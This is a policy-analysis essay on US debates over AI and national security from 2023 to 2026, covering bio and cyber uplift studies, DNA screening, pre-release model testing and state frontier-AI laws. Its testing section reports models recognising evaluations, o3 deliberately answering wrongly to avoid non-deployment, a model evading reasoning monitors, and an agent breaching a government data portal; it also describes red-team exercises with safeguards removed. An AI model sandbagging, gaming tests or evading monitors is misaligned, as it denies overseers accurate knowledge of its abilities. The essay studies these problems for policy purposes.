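The draft required agencies to assess an AI system's effects before using it and to reduce the risks. These requirements covered face matching, surveillance risk scores and immigration decisions, which are common tasks for security agencies. Toomey (2023), in *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, called the result a "two-tiered approach," with weaker protection where errors could do some of the greatest harm. One of his examples was the Automated Targeting System, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to judge whether travelers are a threat. The system relies on secret rules and can lead to long detentions at the border, and the department had published no data on its accuracy.

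Patel's best evidence came from the government's own reviewers. In 2020, the DHS intelligence office used social media to compile dossiers on racial justice protesters, and the department's lawyers later found that staff did not understand the difference between protected speech and threats. Intelligence officials who checked visa applicants' social media accounts concluded that the checks added "no value" to the screening.

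She also described the FBI's face recognition system. To judge such a system, an auditor needs to know how often it finds a person who is in the database and how often it picks out the wrong person. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the FBI had tested the first rate in only one scenario and had not tested the second. The FBI said the system could have no false matches because it produced leads, not identifications. This is a poor excuse, because each search could return up to 50 faces, and a lead can put an innocent person under investigation.

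These findings make a strong case for testing, but they reveal less about the most secret systems because, as Toomey acknowledged, he had only limited public information.

Toomey asked for the same basic safeguards across the government, with exceptions only for particular uses where an agency had publicly shown a security need. He wanted the president to order this at once and Congress to legislate if necessary. He noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already recommended that security agencies assess AI's effects on privacy, free expression and equal protection. Matheny had served on that commission, so part of the national security establishment already agreed with the ACLU on this point.

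Patel made the same main request and added four others:

- independent oversight, either by a new body or by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews secret counterterrorism programs;
- a privacy law that would also cover data the government buys;
- more public information about the systems in use;
- a better way for people to challenge decisions that rely on AI.

Secrecy is a reason to withhold some test results, since a smuggler who knew how border screening worked could avoid it, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests. An oversight board with security clearances could read the results in private. At the same forum, Tseng requested regulatory waivers, which would have loosened requirements instead of adding them. Michèle Flournoy of CNAS told Miller that nobody was proposing to adopt AI "willy nilly" and that the Pentagon's ethical principles underlay the whole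 discussion. Toomey had noted that the Pentagon's toolkit for helping its staff use AI responsibly was voluntary.

*Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (Laperruque, 2024), presented for CDT to the House Homeland Security Committee in May 2024, discussed how AI could strengthen national security while protecting human rights. By then the budget office had issued its final rules with the exemption still in place. In October 2024 Biden signed a separate memorandum on national security AI. The framework that came with it banned some uses and required security agencies to assess and test others that could do serious harm. This was part of what Patel and Toomey had wanted, but the framework allowed waivers and left enforcement largely to the agencies.

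These were executive actions, which a later president could change without Congress. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the oversight board Patel had wanted to strengthen, leaving it without a quorum. His budget office replaced the civilian rules that April, and the new version also exempts national security systems.

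## Whether AI would help attackers build biological and cyber weapons

The think-tank experts based their case for controlling frontier models mostly on disasters that had not happened. At a hearing on September 19, 2023, two of them disagreed about how much AI added to the danger.

Alstott wrote that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. He said they could help with everything from the idea to its execution, and that better models would eventually let one person kill millions. Murdick answered that the information was already easy to get. In his written statement, he said press coverage of chatbots and pandemics "may exaggerate the threat" and called chatbots a convenient tool for gathering public information.

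### What Alstott and Murdick disagreed about

The coverage Murdick had in mind followed a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students asked chatbots about causing a pandemic and got relevant answers. But the exercise involved only about three groups and had no proper comparison with students who lacked a chatbot, according to a summary of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Murdick objected that the students could have found the same material online. He wanted Congress to control physical things instead, such as custom DNA that anyone can order by mail.

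When Senator Hassan questioned him, Alstott said that someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to get the nuclear material, but a contagious disease multiplies in its victims' bodies. He therefore thought that information had been the last barrier to biological weapons. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record, he also told the senators that there had been "fairly recent close-ish calls within the classified record," which the public cannot check.

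Both men wanted controls on synthetic DNA, but they differed mainly on what was still holding attackers back. A chatbot that summarizes and explains published papers changes little if terrorists fail because they lack materials or can't do the lab work, but it could change a lot if they fail because they can't understand the papers. The historical record fits either explanation. A database of terrorism covering 50 years lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 attacks of all kinds, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero.

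An experiment could help show whether AI gives attackers an advantage by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Alstott acknowledged to Hassan that RAND had not finished its own experiment of this kind, but he had already told her subcommittee, without qualification, that the models could assist an attack.

### RAND's experiment

RAND published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. The report includes an exchange with a model dated three days after Alstott testified, so the work was still going on at the time of his testimony.

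The main comparison used 12 of the teams. RAND wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company, and gave each to three teams. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and each of the other two also had a different unnamed language model, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

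Eight experts judged the plans, four on the biology and four on the operation. They scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their differences, and scored again. RAND then multiplied the biology score by the operations score and took the square root. This lowers the overall score of a plan that is good in only one respect. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, whereas two scores of 3 give 3.

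| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The teams with a model did slightly worse on average, by 0.22 points, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an attacker to carry out. RAND concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

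But the experiment had so few teams that it could only have detected a large effect. RAND estimated that the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about one point on the nine-point scale. The published scores are consistent with any effect between a model lowering a plan's score by about 1.2 points and raising it by about 0.8.

Two of the three extra teams had practical operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. Even with a model's help, they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest results of all. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest. That score is less alarming because only four experts judged the plan, without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs also suggested that the team owed its success in biology to careful reading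 of published research. Murdick could have cited this result to support his position.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND had overstated its finding when it announced that language models did not increase the risk of an attack. The teams only wrote plans and did no lab work. He also noted, as RAND acknowledged, that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

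The models did discuss biological attacks with the teams, so Alstott's claim that they could "assist" was true in a loose sense. But RAND judged that the models' answers generally matched what was already on the internet. A senator deciding whether to regulate AI mainly needed to know whether the models gave attackers something extra, and RAND found no sign that they did. Alstott should have told the subcommittee that it was still unknown whether they did.

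The study didn't prove him wrong, either. He had spoken of carrying out an attack as well as planning one, and RAND tested only planning. LLM A refused many questions from RAND's teams, so the result partly reflects its safeguards, and RAND did not test models with their safeguards removed. It also did not estimate how far the models fell short. Only later studies could test Alstott's prediction that the risk would grow with each generation of models.

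### What later studies found

OpenAI ran its own experiment at about the same time. Participants worked alone, some with GPT-4 and some without, to find the information needed for one scenario. The company reported "at most a mild uplift" in what people could do with the model's help. According to Walsh, critics objected to a statistical correction OpenAI applied, because without it the improvement would have been statistically significant.

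Anthropic's trials suggest that the models became more useful over the next year or so. In 2024 it found no significant benefit from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts, only some of whom had the model. In a 2025 trial on acquiring biological weapons, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. That result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. Trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants, so the exact multiple is unreliable.

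Two larger studies from February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology to solve difficult problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which probably made the novices look better than they were. But the models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

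Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, work in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. None involved a dangerous pathogen. About half the novices could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off, and the others had only the internet.

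Four of the 77 participants with AI finished the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group usually got further before stopping, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. AI may therefore have really helped these novices, but a huge benefit is unlikely.

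During the study, the participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Murdick had told the senators in 2023 that people could learn basic lab techniques from YouTube.

Both results can be right, because a model can answer a written problem correctly but can't do the lab work, and the models often chose the wrong materials when the task required choosing them. The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a complete beginner working alone could have done in mid-2025, but a poor guide to what a trained biologist could do with the models of late 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the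 answers.

RAND's researchers don't all agree on how to interpret the evidence. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on the hands-on skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed a complex chemical synthesis to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire such skills, though one success is weak evidence of how many others tried and failed.

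AI can also take over some of the computer work. In another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could make a start at operating specialized biology software that might otherwise require an expert. In August 2026 RAND recommended nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including tighter access to the most sensitive biological data. The lead author of the recommendations, Steph Guerra, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

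### The companies' ratings of their own models

By 2026 Anthropic was making a stronger claim about its own products than RAND's experiment had supported in 2023. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model at CB-1 could help someone make a known type of weapon, and a model at CB-2 could help make a new type. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources.

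Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) similarly reports that the company's assessments indicated Fable 5, which is available to the public, could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else." RAND had looked for such capabilities in 2023 and not found them. Because of this risk, Anthropic uses a smaller AI system to detect risky biology requests and send them to a weaker model. At release, this filter blocked almost all biology questions. An August update cut the number of diverted requests by about 85 percent, but the filter still blocks professional work in areas such as virology.

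The rating is more believable because it kept biologists and drug developers from using Anthropic's best public model for their work, a drawback for a company that might otherwise exaggerate its model's powers to impress customers. But outsiders can't easily check the rating. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's September 2026 finding that the newer Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, and noted that the finding depended heavily on tests run with human participants. The most recent automated test for that threshold that it knew of was from May.

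So Murdick was probably right about the models of 2023, and Alstott was right that this would not last. The size of the danger is still uncertain. It depends on how many people could turn a model's help into a working weapon and whether the filters would stop them, and none of the human trials tested that with the models of late 2026.

### Cyber weapons

Matheny's warnings about cyber weapons drew less debate in 2023. In April he advised the Defense Department to prepare for "the automated development of cyber weapons." He told senators the same day that models could help develop "very capable cyber weapons," according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*. He offered no measurements, and few existed in early 2023.

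There are now many studies of AI and cyber weapons, partly because cyber weapons are much easier to study than biological ones. A researcher can build a copy of a company's network and let a model attack it from start to finish, but nobody could responsibly run a comparable test with a disease.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra meets the threshold when it has the right tools and access, and describes extra protections against misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released the same month, had the strongest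 cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, then tested Astra and reported on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had not planted any weakness, and the models had to do original security research to get in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

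The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. An alert security team might have caught the models. The institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's rating. In 2023 Matheny had feared that AI would give many more people weapons that only governments then had. A skilled break-in for less than $200 comes close to what he described.

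Real-world attacks also increased that fall. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the breaches probably involved AI. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

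The British agency found that these attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Matheny had worried most about a stolen American model, which he expected to produce the worst weapons. The attackers' methods were familiar, though AI made them faster and cheaper, and the agency thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. Better protection for frontier models would have done little to keep attackers from using open ones, but it would matter more for abilities like those the British institute had measured in Astra.

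The evidence for Matheny's cyber warning is much stronger than for Alstott's biological one, because governments have recorded actual cyberattacks and an independent laboratory has watched a model carry out a difficult one. But a smaller chance of a biological attack might still deserve more of Congress's attention, since nobody can recall a contagious disease, while a company can usually restore a hacked network.

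### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Alstott and Murdick agreed on one remedy, which was to screen DNA orders. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening makes sense whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a library, so Congress could have required it without deciding which witness was right about AI.

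In 2023 federal law did not require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, and the guidelines the Department of Health and Human Services had published in 2010 were voluntary. Many large suppliers screened anyway, but an attacker could look for one that did not, and the companies that screened bore a cost that those suppliers avoided. Murdick wanted screening to be mandatory for every provider. Alstott also asked for a shared screening system that would keep costs down and be updated continuously.

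At the September hearing, Allen pointed out that biosecurity rules work mostly from lists of known pathogens, and that AI might help someone design one that isn't on any list. He wanted the government to fund research into recognizing dangerous sequences that nobody has seen before. The problem has since become more pressing, because AI agents have done better than the typical human expert in tests of evading DNA screening, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Screening would still catch cruder attempts, but the software will need regular improvement.

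In July 2023, before the three men testified, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act to require screening. The bill would have made the health department write binding rules for suppliers, but Congress never passed it.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the White House science office to draw up a screening framework, and told agencies that fund biological research to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The office published the framework in April 2024, and the purchasing condition was due to start a year later. An executive order could attach this condition to federal money but could not impose a general duty on private companies, so a customer without a federal grant could still buy from a supplier that did not screen.

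Within days of the order, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked senators to close that gap. In the center's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, he recommended giving the health department the power to require every buyer to use a supplier that screens, whoever was paying. That would have needed a new law.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In May he signed an order on the safety of biological research that told the science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version, which left researchers unsure what they had to do. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July, called for mandatory screening at institutions that receive federal research money, and for enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' assurances. The plan was a policy statement and did not bind anyone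 by itself.

Screening had support from both administrations and from experts who disagreed about AI, but by January 2026 the universal requirement that Murdick had asked for in 2023 had appeared only in bills. In December 2025 Pannu (2025), a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, again asked a House subcommittee to pass a law on gene synthesis. The next month Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen.

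## Testing models before release

Even the developers of a new AI model don't know everything it can do, so someone has to test it to find out. Nobody has a list of dangers to check it against, the way a DNA supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. RAND's witnesses, the company leaders and the ethics researchers all told Congress in 2023 that they wanted more testing. But they had different tests in mind, and only a few of them wanted the government to keep a model off the market if it failed.

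### What the witnesses meant by testing

Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested at his subcommittee's first AI hearing, in May, that independent laboratories could publish scorecards for AI models, like nutrition labels on food. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "a great idea." He said companies should publish the strengths and weaknesses they found before release, and independent auditors should publish results too.

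Blumenthal's example was a test NIST already ran on face recognition software. That software does one job, and each question has a right answer, so NIST can count the errors. Gary Marcus supported labels but warned that they would be harder to produce for language models, because testers would need to know what was in the training data. He wanted independent scientists to examine the models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial.

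Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted assessments for high-risk systems. These would cost little to run, but companies would be assessing the systems they sell.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted tests at regular checkpoints during training, so that a developer could deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. The tests would first cover misuse in biology, computer security and radiological materials, and could later cover bias, privacy, child safety, copyright and whether an autonomous system could escape control. He thought outside groups and the government should lead the testing in areas where they had special expertise.

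| Witness | Who would test | Main harms | When | Public results? | Could a failed test stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alstott, RAND | Independent assessors | Threats to national security | Before and during training; before release | Not stated | Yes |
| Murdick, CSET | Outside auditors, including government ones | Failures of many kinds | Mostly in use | Not stated | Not proposed |
| Altman, OpenAI | The company and independent auditors | Self-copying, manipulation, biological agents | Before release | Yes | Yes, through licensing |
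| Amodei, Anthropic | Outside groups and government, with NIST overseeing | Weapons first, then bias, privacy and others | During training; before release | Not stated | Yes |
| Montgomery, IBM | The company | Bias and other effects on the public | For high-risk uses | Not stated | Not proposed |
| Delangue, Hugging Face | Anyone with a copy of the model | Bias, misinformation, copyright | During a staged release and afterward | Yes | Not proposed |
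| Chowdhury, Harvard | Independent researchers and the public | Discrimination, harmful content | Mostly in use | Yes | Not proposed |

The witnesses disagreed about publicity largely because they had different harms in mind. Rumman Chowdhury wanted to end testing behind closed doors, and publishing the results of a bias test does little damage. But a full account of how a model helped design a virus would help the next attacker. Jeff Alstott's proposed safe harbor would have let companies and agencies tell each other about such faults without necessarily making them public. A government could publish whether a model had passed and keep the details secret, but none of the witnesses worked out such a compromise.

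Alstott and Chowdhury were further apart on the power to stop a release. Alstott told Senator Maggie Hassan that the government could check certain models and give each "a green light or a red light," according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Chowdhury's testers would have had to rely on publicity, existing law or the company's willingness to fix a fault. That might be enough for a photo-cropping program, which the company can correct the following week, but it would not be enough for a model that a company was about to publish for anyone to download.

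### Why Matheny did not think rules for uses were enough

Jason Matheny of RAND told the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee in June that officials might not know enough to list the uses of the largest models in advance. In answer to a later question about cybersecurity, he said that models that write ordinary computer code could also write offensive cyber weapons, perhaps on a scale beyond what even governments could then manage. A programmer and a criminal may ask a model for nearly the same thing, so a rule based on the user's purpose is hard to apply before damage occurs.

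Other products are easier to test because they have a settled purpose. At the same hearing, the investor Shahin Farshchi said that if human drivers make an error that causes an accident every 100,000 miles, a self-driving car must be shown to do at least as well. Matheny similarly suggested comparing medical AI with current practice. A general-purpose model has no single job to compare with a human's. Matheny therefore wanted testers to look for dangerous abilities directly, whatever the developer meant the model to do.

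This doesn't fully solve the problem he had identified, because a red team also has to guess what people might do with a model. Chowdhury's team at Twitter had missed faults that members of the public found. A larger, more varied group will think of more possibilities, but a laboratory can't invite thousands of strangers to test whether a model will help them make a pathogen.

Representative Jay Obernolte of California disliked the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it made software sound human. He preferred measurable qualities such as robustness and repeatability. Matheny replied that engineers trust a system when it behaves as predicted and stays safe and reliable in many environments, and gave seat belts and antilock brakes as examples. This definition is useful, but it is harder for a chatbot to meet than for a seat belt, because many people deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards.

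### Testing before open publication

Representative Brian Babin of Texas asked Matheny how the country could keep basic AI research open without helping its enemies. Matheny limited his answer to the largest models, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's record. He wanted the government to require some red teaming and evaluation of them "before we unleash this thing into the world" and can't take it back.

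Clément Delangue of Hugging Face answered that secrecy had slowed the United States more than China. His company's users had shared more than 200,000 open models, 5,000 of them in the previous week. He also differed on how to make models safe, because he believed that outsiders who could examine models and their data would find faults the developers had missed. He cited Bloom, an open language model that Stanford researchers had rated as the most compliant with the European Union's draft AI Act.

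The Stanford rating is weak evidence against Matheny. The researchers graded companies largely on what they disclosed, such as their data sources, energy use and test results. An open project naturally does well on disclosure, but that is little indication of whether its model could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

Delangue's argument about the number of models is stronger, because no agency could test 5,000 a week. But Matheny asked for tests of only the largest models, which few organizations could afford to train in 2023.

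Their positions were also closer than the exchange suggested. Delangue listed "staged releases" among his company's safeguards, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first and then widens access in steps. A developer could include Matheny's red teaming in one of those steps. They still disagreed over whether the law should require red teaming and whether a bad result should prevent the last step.

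Tests of an open model also have to cover what it could do after other people modify it. OpenAI tried this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level, and this contributed to the decision to publish. Matheny had wanted this kind of test, although OpenAI chose the method, ran the test and decided what counted as passing.

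### Whether the tests work

Alstott had told senators that the science of assessing dangerous abilities was in its infancy, and Amodei said the same of the science of testing in general. Amodei added that it was hard to learn everything a system might do wrong "without broadly deploying it to users," which is awkward for his position that models should pass tests before deployment. He suggested that a planned national pool of computing for researchers could help fund better tests.

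One main use of testing is to find out what a model can do. If a model breaks into a copy of a company's network, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did for the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, the testers know it has that ability. If it fails, they know less, since someone with better tools or more patience might have succeeded with the same model. A dangerous result is therefore stronger evidence than a reassuring one, and an agency that approves every model without a dangerous result will sometimes approve one only because it was tested poorly.

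The other use of testing is to predict how a model will behave after release. These predictions are reliable only if the model acts the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, and by 2025 researchers had good reasons to doubt that it does.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each type, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, and the human comparison group about 92 percent. The models mostly had no special training for this.

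A model's recognition that it is being tested sometimes changes the result. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, and the model misbehaved more in some of the tests, so its good behavior had apparently depended in part on the suspicion.

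A model can also hide an ability. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that o3 had found a planted document implying that OpenAI would not deploy a model that did too well in chemistry. In its written reasoning, o3 decided to get some answers wrong. The researchers set up the situation to see whether this could happen, so it doesn't show how often it does. But it is a direct problem for Alstott's plan, which uses test results to decide whether a model reaches the public.

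The problem persisted in late 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted that November in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers had caught o3 by reading its reasoning, so better evasion makes a similar discovery less likely.

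In 2023, Alstott recommended interpretability research, which could let testers rely on more than a model's answers. That research has made progress. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that the company was running monitors on its products based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defense.

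Some faults are found only after release. In 2023, Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and it sent voters to an invented address. Altman replied that OpenAI could detect someone producing many such tweets, which it can do only by monitoring how customers use the product. The examples were more serious three years later. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In one, an agent had breached an Australian government health data portal in June.

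Testing is still useful, because it has found dangerous abilities that companies then guarded against. But the evidence gives little support for treating a pass as proof of safety. It favors combining tests with the incident reports that Murdick had requested over relying on a single test before release.

### The federal testing institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the president signed his executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside NIST, the agency that Amodei had suggested and that Matheny had wanted to receive more money. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to delay a product.

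The U.S. AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. In the American tests, the model solved 45 percent of 40 public computer security challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models tested. The institutes published their results on December 18, 2024, nearly two weeks after OpenAI released the finished model. The results gave outsiders an independent measurement they would not otherwise have had, but too late to inform their views on whether OpenAI should release o1.

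The institute also had no permanent legal basis. A Senate committee approved a bill in July 2024 that would have provided one, but Congress did not pass it before its term ended. A new administration could therefore change the institute's purpose without going through Congress.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute's agreements and guidelines had been voluntary. Testing continued, and Lutnick told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for threats such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These were close to the subjects Alstott and Amodei had wanted to prioritize. Broader safety concerns received less emphasis, and the center took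 on the new task of assessing foreign AI.

That September the center published a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The study found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. The finding is useful to a business choosing a model, but DeepSeek had already published its models, so nobody could withhold them.

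### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Blumenthal had wanted more than voluntary tests. At the July 2023 hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, he listed licensing and testing by "objective third parties" among the ideas he saw gaining agreement. On September 29, 2025, he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy run the tests instead. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the secretary of energy to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

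Participation would be mandatory for developers whose systems exceed a set amount of training compute, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure Matheny had used in June 2023. Developers would also have to hand over materials on request. These might include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department would have 90 days to set up the program, and a developer that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

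The bill is weaker than Alstott's red light. It forbids a developer to deploy a covered system unless the developer takes part in the program and supplies what the department requests, but it does not make a bad result a reason to refuse deployment. A company that cooperated fully could still release a model that did terribly on every test, though it might hesitate to do so after the government had seen the results.

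The department would also have to send Congress detailed recommendations for federal oversight each year. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that although the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, the compulsory disclosure and fines amount to regulation and would certainly lead to more. The blog adds that the bill provides no new money. This is a serious weakness, since the department would need expert staff within three months to test the most advanced models.

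The bill follows Dewey Murdick's advice to collect evidence before building a larger system, and it makes participation mandatory, as RAND's witnesses wanted. It has not become law. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and a summary from June 2026 shows no later action.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

The states went further than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on the same day Hawley introduced his bill, and the law took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe any role outside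 evaluators played.

This makes some results public, as Altman had proposed in 2023, but the company still designs the tests and decides how to respond to the results. It breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or misleads the public about the risks, but not merely because its model does badly on the tests.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer may use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it, and a test before release would miss the danger from that use.

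The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A failed test would then have had legal force, because a company that knew of a serious danger could hardly call the risk reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for most incidents.

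Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law with this requirement. The law takes effect in 2027 and the audits start in 2028. Chowdhury had thought the auditing profession too small, and the delay gives it some time to grow.

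An annual audit can check whether a company follows sound procedures, but it is too infrequent to test each model before release. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he was due to sign on May 21. He rejected that draft hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that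 the final text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. This is consistent with BGR's account if Politico had obtained the scaled-back version.

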